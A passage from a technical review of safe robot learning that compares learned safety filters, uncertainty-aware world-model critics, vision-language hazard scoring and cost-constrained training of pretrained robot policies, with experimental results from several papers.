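One weakness of the search is that it uses the value to rate each candidate velocity as if the robot were already moving at it. In practice, a robot running at 3 metres per second covers some ground before it slows to 1. He and colleagues assume that the recovery policy tracks commands closely enough for this not to matter.

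He and colleagues set the threshold at −0.05 instead of zero so that recovery starts slightly early. This allows for errors in the learned value without interrupting too often. The exact choice made little difference to the collision rate, which stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1.

The main simulated test placed eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, much more densely than in most of the training. One baseline was a single policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty on collisions. The speeds are for successful runs only.

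| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Lagrangian policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Agile But Safe | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile But Safe, abrupt collision signal | 81.7% | 14.7% | 3.6% | 2.27 m/s |
| Lagrangian policy with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

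Adding recovery to the fast policy removed about three quarters of the collisions, but most of those runs timed out instead of succeeding, which is still better than crashing at 3 metres per second. The robot gets stuck where obstacles are dense, much as the arm stalled over the bag of Skittles.

The fourth row shows the effect of changing how the collision signal is defined. A raw signal jumps from −1 to 1 at impact. He et al. instead raise it gradually over the ten steps before each collision. Without this change, the collision rate more than doubled.

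Agile But Safe also did better than the Lagrangian policy, with fewer collisions and a speed almost 50% higher. Tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. He and colleagues trained three versions of each method with different rewards for speed, and the most cautious version of Agile But Safe beat the most successful Lagrangian version on success rate (85.8% to 82.5%), collision rate (2.9% to 10.9%) and speed (1.87 to 1.69 metres per second). The last row of the table shows that the two approaches can be combined, but this further reduces speed and success.

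On the real robot, Agile But Safe succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs on each of three courses. Its only collision happened in a dim corridor, where the camera network missed an object. The value function was trained only with stationary obstacles. The robot still dodged people and a moving stroller, but He and colleagues warn that it may not avoid anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot.

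### What was built by hand

The two systems divide the work between engineering and learning quite differently.

| Part | Yang and colleagues, real robot | Agile But Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Falling | Hitting an obstacle |
| Takeover | Hand-set limits | Learned value at or above −0.05 |
| Handing back | After one second | Learned value below −0.05 |
| Recovery | Conventional controller with a physics model | Learned policy that follows a safe velocity |
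| Training of the task policy | Mostly on the robot | In simulation |

The difference in the last row affects what each experiment can show. Yang and colleagues tested whether a robot can stay safe while it learns. In *Agile But Safe*, training ended before the policy ran on the real robot, so the hardware runs show only how safely the trained policy behaves.

Hand-set limits are easy to inspect and change, but they don't separate unusual gaits from dangerous ones. When Yang and colleagues tightened the limits in the catwalk task, falls dropped from 335 to 275, but reward dropped from 1,575 to 677. A learned value can account for the speed, the goal and the obstacles together, but nobody can see directly why it triggered.

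### Humanoids in 2026

Several groups have since applied learned values to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate whether a balancing policy could return the robot to a steady stance within three seconds. If the estimate is unfavorable or too uncertain, the balancing policy takes over from the walking policy.

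A simulated robot that mostly walks and stands normally rarely reaches the positions that follow a hard shove, so the network's predictions may be overconfident there. Feng and colleagues therefore train another policy to push the robot into unfamiliar states from which it might still recover. In a test with unfamiliar pushes, this raised the share of recoverable states that the network correctly identified from 67% to 89%.

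They then pushed a simulated walking robot for up to 0.3 seconds at a time. The monitor cut the share of trials with a fall from 12.2% to 8.9%. It had flagged every fall in advance, so most of the remaining falls happened because the balancing policy couldn't save the robot. *Recovery RL* had the same problem in its mazes. In trials without pushes, where the walking policy suffered from sensor noise and blackouts, falls dropped from 35.0% to 10.6%, but the monitor interrupted 93% of the trials. Under the hardest pushes, a confident prediction of a fall came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which might leave time to protect the robot. The tests on the real G1 were demonstrations without failure counts.

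An emergency stop can make a running humanoid fall. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy and two networks that predict whether it will work. One estimates the probability of a successful stop, and the other estimates a reach-avoid value. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted success for the last five control steps. Otherwise it damps its joints and falls.

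The stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. In a separate test on states like those in training, the two networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that ended in a fall (3.9%) and rejected about one in ten stops that would have worked. Most of the accuracy came from requiring five approvals in a row. With the share of good stops accepted held equal, this rule cut wrong approvals from 12.7% to 4.1%, while using two networks instead of one cut them only from 4.9% to 4.1%. On the human movements, a combined check without the five-approval rule wrongly approved 18.5% of the failures, so the 3.9% rate may not hold for unfamiliar motion.

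Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on the real G1, 30 for each of five movements with increasing danger scores. The robot failed to stop in 3, 1 and 1 trials for the three movements with the lowest scores, in about half for the fourth, and in 28 for the fifth. The value therefore clearly distinguished the two most dangerous movements from the rest. However, Long and colleagues did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own output, which makes the test partly circular.

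*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) corrects the humanoid's actions instead of switching policies. A network takes the proposed action and outputs a similar but safer one. The task policy trains with this filter on, using only the task reward. In a walking task where the robot had to keep clear of a protected area, it stayed safe 99.95% of the time and earned 97% as much reward as it did without the filter. If no safe action exists, the filter searches for the least harmful one. The robot learned to respond to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from the area where a person would be standing. Like Feng and colleagues, Zhang, Singh and colleagues show the real robot only in demonstrations.

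### Why walking suits these methods

A stumbling robot falls or recovers within a few seconds. Feng and colleagues consider a period of three seconds, or 150 control steps, so training only has to connect the outcome to recent actions. By contrast, a kitchen robot might balance a milk carton badly on a fridge shelf, and the carton might not fall until someone opens the door an hour later.

Simulation also saves time and avoids real crashes. The 200,000 episodes used to learn the value in *Agile But Safe* would take about 18 days of running on a real robot, with thousands of crashes. Some filters also run simulations while the robot is moving. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes one for the Go2, another four-legged robot, that simulates possible footsteps while the frozen walking policy keeps running at 50 control steps per second. Simulators still model ground contact imperfectly, which may be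 why Yang and colleagues' learned recovery policy did worse than the conventional controller on the real A1.

In many tasks, including walking and dancing, falling is also bad for a walking robot and standing still is usually safe. Long and colleagues could therefore train on walking alone and reuse the result on other movements. The task's goal can complicate this. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, it rarely got across with a filter that only avoided failure. It often did with a reach-avoid filter, but it could still fall after landing because that filter didn't cover what happened after the robot reached the far side. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe afterwards succeeded much more often, and it worked on the real robot.

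If the walking controller handles balance, a filter can ignore the legs. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) reports that a real Go2 avoided a small drone using a filter that treats the robot as a simple vehicle with a speed and a heading. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes a camera-based filter for a Go2 that learned from only an hour of collision-free driving. Ten times a second, it chooses between turning left, turning right and going straight. The robot moves at a fixed 0.5 metres per second, so it travels 5 centimetres between decisions, whereas it would travel 31 centimetres at the top speed of *Agile But Safe*.

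Manipulation lacks most of these advantages. What counts as harm changes with the object and the instruction, and there may be no single pose that is safe for every object the robot could hold. Spilled sweets and flexible bags are also harder to simulate than a rigid robot on a floor. Feng and colleagues say their method still needs testing on dexterous manipulation.

Avoiding obstacles with an arm is closer to the walking problem. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) reports moving a reachability filter unchanged from simulation to a real Franka arm, without retraining the arm's policy. The obstacle was a ball 10 centimetres across, and a motion-capture system supplied the ball's position to the filter.

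## When is a learned critic wrong?

Most robots have no motion-capture system, so their critics have to learn from camera recordings. Such a critic can miss hazards or intervene needlessly, depending on the source of its error.

| Source of error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Somebody marks an image of a spill as safe | Missed hazards, or needless interventions if the mistake is the other way round |
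| Few examples near the boundary | Recordings show upright cartons and fallen ones, but hardly any leaning | Either, because the critic has to guess where the boundary lies |
| A world model that predicts the wrong future | The model imagines that a falling carton rights itself | Mostly missed hazards |
| Conditions unlike the training data | The floor is wet, or the bag is stiffer | Missed hazards if the filter trusts its predictions, needless interventions if it treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe |

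Errors in the world model's predictions mostly cause the critic to miss hazards, because the reachability recursion uses the best next action. Wrongly predicting an escape after just one of many actions raises the safety score, while wrongly predicting a disaster after an action lowers it only if that action was the best one.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into the zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate the zone as safe. The predicted state looks ordinary, so a check for strange-looking predictions would not catch the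 mistake. Their method, UNISafe, instead checks whether the combination of current state and action is similar to those in the training data.

UNISafe trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. They learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. Each one outputs a mean and a spread. The disagreement score is

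u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If five networks all predict the same wide range of outcomes, as they should for a bouncing ball, the two terms are equal and u is 0. If they make five equally narrow predictions that don't overlap, u is log 5, or about 1.6. The score therefore separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.

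Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold ε for this score. UNISafe then changes the safety margin to

min( l, κ(ε − u) )

where *l* is the failure classifier's margin and κ is a scaling factor. Suppose *l* is 0.8, κ is 1, and u exceeds ε by 0.3. The new margin is −0.3, so the step counts as a failure even though the classifier sees nothing wrong. The critic and recovery policy train on this margin in imagination, as in the original Latent Safety Filter, and learn to avoid unfamiliar situations along with known failures.

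In one test, the car's training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, with no examples of failure at all.

| Rule for unfamiliar steps | Safe states classified as safe | Unsafe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement score, calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% |
| Disagreement score, threshold 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |
| Disagreement score, threshold 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Plain variance of the ensemble | 88% | 97% |
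| Familiarity of the predicted state alone | 99% | 56% |

The threshold mattered more than the choice between disagreement and plain variance. The test also suits the method unusually well, because every unsafe region was unfamiliar by design.

Another test examined the effect of sparse data near the boundary. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the recordings contained 1,000 expert drives that never entered an unsafe state and only 50 random drives that might have entered one. The original filter classified too many unsafe states as safe. UNISafe was more accurate and kept the car safe more often in tests from 181 starting points, all with the car heading towards the obstacle.

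A simulated arm then had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
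| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Separating ignorance from randomness helped here. Using plain variance instead prevented slightly more failures, but the arm timed out in 28% of attempts. A filter that learned only from successful recordings, and so had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, still failed in 28% of attempts, so labelled failures remained valuable. Seo and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm playing Jenga, with 720 training recordings that included 90 collapses. When they replayed 50 movements that had brought the tower down, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

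### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Networks that learn from the same data can also make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble had learned only the normal speed, and its members kept making similar predictions, so the disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

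Cao and Bansal measure the prediction error directly. The world model predicts a latent state ẑ, the robot acts, and the encoder infers the actual latent state z from the next camera image. The error is the distance between the two. Past errors determine a radius q around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

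The cap q_max comes from held-out recordings and keeps the search near the prediction. Until the robot has gathered some errors of its own, the filter searches the whole region the cap allows.

The radius is wide enough to cover a share 1 − α of past errors, and α starts at 0.2. If a new error falls outside the radius, α drops by 0.04 and the radius widens. If the error falls inside, α rises by 0.01. One drop offsets four rises, so in the long run about one error in five falls outside the uncapped radius. The error jumped as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, and the filter steered away in time.

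Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures. They then changed the model's time step or gave it camera images several steps old. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. The disagreement score, which had missed the hazard on the slippery patch, caused needless interventions in this test. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often and failed much less than the Latent Safety Filter.

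Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With each filter, they replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, only UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. The replays don't react to the filter the way a task policy would, so they can't show whether a filter would make the robot stall.

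The method can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the slippery patch starts right next to the obstacle. The value V still comes from the faulty world model, so if V is too high everywhere within the radius, taking the minimum won't reveal the danger.

### Constraints given in words

A user can also create unfamiliar conditions by asking the robot to avoid something new. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one reachability critic to follow constraints such as "avoid the milk box". The critic takes its input from the vision-language part of π0.5, which combines the camera images, the user's instruction and the robot's joint positions. They compared this general filter with filters trained for a single object or block, using 50 simulated scenes per task.

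| Task and measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

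The general filter did better at stacking, where the constraints differ only in which block they refer to, so one network can share what it learns across them. Neither approach worked well for avoiding objects. Even the better filter allowed collisions in about half the scenes, and the robot did almost no wiping.

A filter that avoids everything could also reduce collisions, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether theirs responded to the object named in the constraint. They steered the robot towards either that object or another that it was allowed to touch. In the block-moving task, the robot hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. With objects new to the filter, the rates were 52% and 60%. The gap shrank from 48 points to 8, so the filter barely distinguished new forbidden objects from new permitted ones, and it both missed hazards and blocked harmless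 contact. In the wiping task, the gap fell from 18 points to 14.

New block colours caused less trouble. With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of scenes, about the same as before, but with four blocks the rate dropped from 64% to 44%. When both colours and shapes were new, the three-block rate was 72%. All these constraints follow patterns used in training, either "avoid" an object or "grasp" a block, so the tests don't cover an instruction such as "keep the bottle upright".

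### Can a vision-language model supply the labels?

Tabbara and colleagues computed their training margins from object positions in the simulator. Asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a failure would be much easier to extend to spills and other harms that have no simple formula. They tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Two models classified every image as safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the failures but correctly classified only 35.6% of the safe images.

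A critic trained on labels from most of these models would therefore miss hazards. The task was difficult partly because any movement of the named object from its starting position counted as a failure, and a single image may not show that movement.

Some methods use a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no label. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a sentence. While a simulated car learned to drive, CLIP, with its weights frozen, compared each camera image with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as a car about to crash. The car earned a reward bonus for similarity to the safe captions, scaled by a confidence weight that depended on the difference between the two groups' scores. The method also used the average danger score when updating the Lagrangian weight λ.

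They claimed that CLIP detects danger before the collision, so the penalty can rise in advance. They showed one drive where the danger score rose several steps before contact. In the medium setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of episodes with a cost over four times the budget fell from 41% to 26%.

### Testing whether the score anticipates a crash

Accidents can fall even if the score does not predict them, for example because the bonus makes the car drive less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested the prediction separately on a racing task. It checked whether each score was higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a contact than at other times. Every AUROC was between 0.149 and 0.497, so even the danger score tended to be lower before a contact.

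The danger term also had almost no effect on λ. Across 8,572 updates, it never exceeded 0.005, while the difference between the cost and its budget was typically about 15. Even a perfect danger score would lose its information about when danger occurs, because the update uses an average over thousands of steps. The safety results also changed.

| MetaDrive setting | June: without CLIP → with CLIP | September: without CLIP → with CLIP |
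|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

The June evaluation used scenarios numbered from 10,000 upwards to keep them separate from the training set, but the simulator uses only the remainder after dividing the number by 10,000, so scenario 10,007 is the same as training scenario 7. Traffic could also change randomly at each reset, which the September evaluation prevented. Even then, two sets of training runs with the same effective settings differed by about 7 to 8 points. Part of the gain in the hard setting may come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

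An AUROC well below 0.5 can be informative, because a score that reliably falls before a crash could serve as a warning. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) looked for the cause of that fall. They scored drives in which the policy had never received a signal from CLIP, so the score couldn't have influenced the driving. For about 20 steps before contact, the confidence weight fell relative to contact-free moments from the same episode. The fall remained when they matched moments by the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle.

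Several further controls suggest that the score was responding to the general scene:

- **Distance.** The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away and 0.34 when they were near. A hazard detector should show the opposite, though the paper did not test the difference formally.
- **Captions.** Adding a negation to the safe captions left the fall in their similarity score nearly unchanged, at 0.51 standard deviations instead of 0.53. Captions about unrelated scenes turned it into a rise.
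- **Cameras.** Of four views of the same drives, only the driver's view showed a clear fall. In two other simulated tasks, different views showed it.

All eight original captions describe a car on a track. The score probably falls when a car drifts out of line and the image no longer looks like that scene. This can happen before a crash whether or not an obstacle is visible.

The last control replaced the confidence weight during training with either a constant or weights replayed from another episode. In the hard MetaDrive setting, the rate of very costly episodes was 28.1% without CLIP, 19.2% with the real weight, 17.6% with a constant weight, and 21.0% with replayed weights. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on the weight matching the current image. However, if Tetteh and Fleming kept the bonus formula from September, the bonus still included CLIP's measure of similarity to the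 safe captions, so the constant weight did not remove all visual information. The difference between the constant weight and no CLIP was also smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.

Together, the later papers overturn the claim in *Seeing Before Colliding* that collisions can be anticipated this way, at least for the racing task they tested, although neither cites that paper. They don't rule out vision-language warnings altogether. With a larger version of CLIP and the same captions, the danger score did rise before contact, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether obstacles caused the rise.

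### Which guarantees survive?

A filter with an exact reachability value, the correct failure set and a correct model of the robot can guarantee that a robot starting in the safe set never leaves it. A learned value breaks this guarantee because nobody knows where its errors are. The remaining guarantees cover individual parts of the filter.

UNISafe guarantees a limit on false alarms. If a new recording comes from the same distribution as the calibration recordings, then with a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of its steps will stay below the disagreement threshold. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, and predictions can still be wrong on familiar steps.

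Cao and Bansal bound how often the prediction error exceeds their radius. For a 100-step run with the settings from the tomato experiment, their theorem gives a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of steps. In a very long run, that limit approaches 45%. The theorem assumes that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter's own recovery actions can break that assumption. Without the cap on the radius, the error would exceed the radius in one in five steps over the long run, under any conditions. But the radius could then grow without limit, and the filter might block everything.

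None of these results bounds the probability of a constraint violation. An engineer can estimate that probability by testing the complete robot, even if the critic makes errors. If 300 independent rollouts contain no violation, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only while the robot, its tasks and its surroundings stay the same as in the tests.

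## How are costs folded into a pretrained policy's objective?

A robot with a learned filter relies on its critic at every step, so any error in the critic can lead to an accident. Engineers can instead use cost estimates only during training, to change the policy itself, and then run the policy alone. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with SPOC, a policy pretrained to find and pick up objects by imitating expert demonstrations in simulated houses. SPOC receives two camera images and an instruction, then picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres forward or turning the gripper by 10 degrees.

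### Hazards in a simulated house

SafeVLA adds a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of violation.

| Cost | The robot incurs it when |
|---|---|
| Corner | it collides in a cramped space |
| Blind spot | it hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see |
| Fragile collection | it disturbs objects in a dense cluster |
| Critical point | it upsets a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
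| Dangerous equipment | it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove |

Some of these costs depend on information available only in a simulator. To find the precarious objects, the simulator pushes each object with a force of 0.2 newtons, records which ones move, and puts everything back. SafeVLA needs this check only during training, whereas a filter on a real robot would have to spot the knife from camera images.

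The policy also has to encounter hazards before it can learn to avoid them, so Zhang and colleagues trained it in 150,000 generated houses with a library of 800,000 objects and many tight corners and crowded surfaces. When they used single rooms without these hazards, the cost per attempt on a navigation task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. They attribute the difference to the hazards, but a robot that trains in single rooms also gets no practice at moving between rooms, which may explain much of the drop in success.

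### Two advantages, one update

SafeVLA trains the policy with PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The difference from what was expected is the action's advantage. SafeVLA calculates one advantage for reward and another for cost. In its simplest form, the cost advantage is

A_c = c + γ V_c(s′) − V_c(s)

where V_c(s) is the total cost to expect from state *s* onwards under the current policy. So this approach needs a cost critic too, though one that scores states instead of state-action pairs.

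Suppose the robot is in a hallway where the critic expects a future cost of 2. It cuts a corner and hits a door, which costs 1, and the expected future cost is still 2. With γ at 0.99, the cost advantage is 1 + 1.98 − 2 = 0.98, so the action was about one violation worse than expected. The policy then trains on a combined advantage,

A = (A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ)

If cutting the corner has a reward advantage of 1.5, the combined advantage is 0.26 when λ is 1, so the robot will cut the corner more often. When λ is 3, the combined advantage is −0.36, so the robot will cut it less often. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises.

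The weight λ starts at 0.001 and follows the usual Lagrangian update. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost the policy reached when trained for reward alone. For navigation, this budget is about 2.3 per attempt. Their formal problem gives each kind of cost its own budget and weight, but the update they describe adds the five costs together and uses a single weight.

SafeVLA uses its cost critic only to update the policy during training, and the robot runs without it afterwards. Unlike the critic in *Recovery RL*, SafeVLA's critic never blocks an action.

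### Results on Safety-CHORES

Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, a benchmark that adds the five costs to three household tasks. Each attempt takes place in a house the policy has not seen and lasts at most 600 steps. The main comparison method, FLaRe, starts from the same SPOC policy and trains it for reward only.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
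|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

SafeVLA reports an 83.58% reduction in total cost over the three tasks, while success rose by about 3 percentage points on average. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty had higher costs than SafeVLA on every task and succeeded less often, completing 45% of the combined tasks. SafeVLA's adjustable weight also beat a range of other fixed penalties, none of which met the cost limit while succeeding as often.

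Of the five cost categories, corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and both dropped sharply. But contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per attempt. The paper claims reductions in every category, which is true only relative to the original SPOC policy. The counts are small, so the rise may be due to chance, but a single budget for the total does allow it. A policy that stops bumping into walls can meet the budget while touching the stove more often, because each contact adds 1 to the total.

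Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned to be cautious in general. They asked GPT-4 to suggest new kinds of violation, such as getting stuck in doorways. The policy's total cost for these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, at least 95% of the violations in each new category also counted under one of the original five, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that were missing from training.

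They also ran the policy on a pair of real robot arms, but they report only that it avoided obstacles in a pick-up task and give no failure counts.

### Practising inside a video model

SafeVLA needs a simulator with a hand-written rule for every cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator and the rules with learned predictions. Its world model is a video generator that takes the current image and an eight-step action chunk and predicts the frames that follow. It can generate video of a whole attempt by using its own frames as input.

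One network scores the imagined frames for task success. Another, the safety head, uses the model's compressed representation of the scene and the proposed chunk to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps. Unlike a safety critic, it doesn't estimate costs beyond those steps. Chaining chunks together extends the predictions further ahead.

SafeDojo doesn't need a value critic because it compares imagined attempts with one another. The policy makes 16 attempts from the same starting image. Each attempt's reward *r* and cost *c* are then measured against the group's averages, in standard deviations:

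A_r = (r − mean reward) / spread of rewards

A_c = (c − mean cost) / spread of costs

The policy trains on A_r − ηA_c, where A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages and η is the Lagrangian weight. An attempt that is one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost scores 0.6 if η is 0.2, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. If η is 0.6, the attempt scores −0.2 and the policy becomes less likely to repeat it. If all 16 attempts in a group are equally dangerous, every cost advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about safety from that group, although η will rise.

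This means the robot doesn't have to collide with anything in the real world while it practises, but the predictors still need examples of collisions to learn from. *SafeDojo* used 750 recordings with a collision and 750 without for each group of four tasks, all from simulation. To adapt the method to a real Franka arm, it used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The trained policy completed 76% of attempts on five real tasks, and 70% without a collision, the best averages of the methods tested. *SafeDojo* advises caution about these results because there were few trials.

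The larger, simulated comparison uses SafeLIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles from *VLSA*. Every method starts from the same version of OpenVLA, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table covers the setting with obstacles close to the target object, and its collision rates are averages of the paper's results for the 16 tasks.

| Further training | Task success | Success without a collision | Attempts with a collision |
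|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 38.6% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| World model, reward only (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

Adding costs to the objective reduced collisions by 8 to 10 percentage points, with or without a world model. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes mostly from completing more tasks, since their collision rates are nearly equal. With obstacles farther away, in positions neither method had trained on, the safe success rate was 49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions.

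More than a quarter of SafeDojo's attempts still hit something, partly because of how it measures cost. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. A three-step collision predicted with certainty adds only 3/16, or about 0.19, so a policy could have a brief collision in every attempt and stay within budget. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting this budget doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint.

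### What the robot gains from a single policy

A robot with a single policy needs no second controller or risk threshold, and it can't get stuck switching between controllers. A filter may push a frozen policy into positions where the policy behaves erratically, as happened with LatentCBF and AEGIS. A policy that is still being trained can learn to continue from the positions it reaches by acting cautiously.

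A policy trained with costs in its objective can also plan around a hazard well before a filter would intervene. The best evidence is the blind-spot cost, which SafeVLA cut from 3.73 to 1.09 per attempt. To avoid an object that has left the camera's view, the robot has to remember it, and SPOC takes the last 100 steps into account. A filter that judged only the current image could not detect the object.

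SafeVLA seems to stay cautious even when it fails at the task. Zhang and colleagues set up scenes with new goals and unfamiliar instructions, in which the robot almost never succeeded. FLaRe kept bumping into things and had an average cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA's policy usually explored for a while and then mostly stopped moving.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the constraint applies only to average cost. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues initially aimed for zero cost in every attempt, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning couldn't solve the stricter version directly. The effect is clearest in the combined task, where the policy met a limit that allowed roughly eight or nine violations per attempt. The limit also holds only under conditions like those in training. When the walls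 and floors changed colour, the cost of the combined task rose from about 9 to 15.3.

On the navigation task, lowering the budget reduced the actual cost, with a slight loss of success at the strictest setting. But *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that small policies trained with a Lagrangian penalty still violated their constraints when the budget was zero. Learned filters don't bound the probability of a violation either, but they may catch a bad action before the robot executes it. SafeVLA has no such check.

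*ShieldVLA* is only partly right that a single weight makes the policy too cautious by penalising cost even where the robot is in no danger. In a safe state, all actions have about the same expected cost, so their cost advantages are near zero and the penalty has little effect. Dividing by 1 + λ does shrink the reward term in every state, which may slow learning. *ShieldVLA* applies no penalty where its critic detects no danger, and it reports lower costs than SafeVLA. But if the critic misses a hazard, no penalty trains the policy to avoid it.

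Oscillation was less of a problem for SafeVLA than for the four-legged robot of Stooke and colleagues. On the navigation task, SafeVLA's cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there. Adding Stooke and colleagues' correction terms lowered the cost slightly on that task, from 1.85 to 1.64, but raised it from 0.37 to 2.27 on the pick-up task. SafeDojo makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, so its weight has little time to adapt and the starting value still needs tuning, which an adjustable weight is supposed to avoid. On one task, safe success was 58% with a starting weight of 0.2, 38% with 0.1 and 26% with 0.6.

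Joint training needs access to the policy's weights and a lot of training. SafeVLA took 15 million steps for each of the simpler tasks and 25 million for the combined one, on eight H100 GPUs. At one action per second, 15 million steps would take a real robot 174 days. SafeDojo trains the policy in a world model, but that model has to be trained first. SafeDojo also needs a policy that gives the probability of each action it picks, and its experiments used a version of OpenVLA that does. A company that buys a robot with a locked policy can use neither method. Even with full access, adding a constraint generally requires more training, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' filter can take a new image of what to avoid.

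## Which works better on the same pretrained policy?

Researchers have tested SafeVLA and the learned filters on different robots, with different tasks and definitions of harm, so the published results can't show which approach is better. A fair test would start every method from the same pretrained policy and use the same harm labels, amount of practice and definition of success. Methods that use a critic would all use the same one, as most of the comparison methods did in *Recovery RL*, though those experiments trained small policies from scratch.

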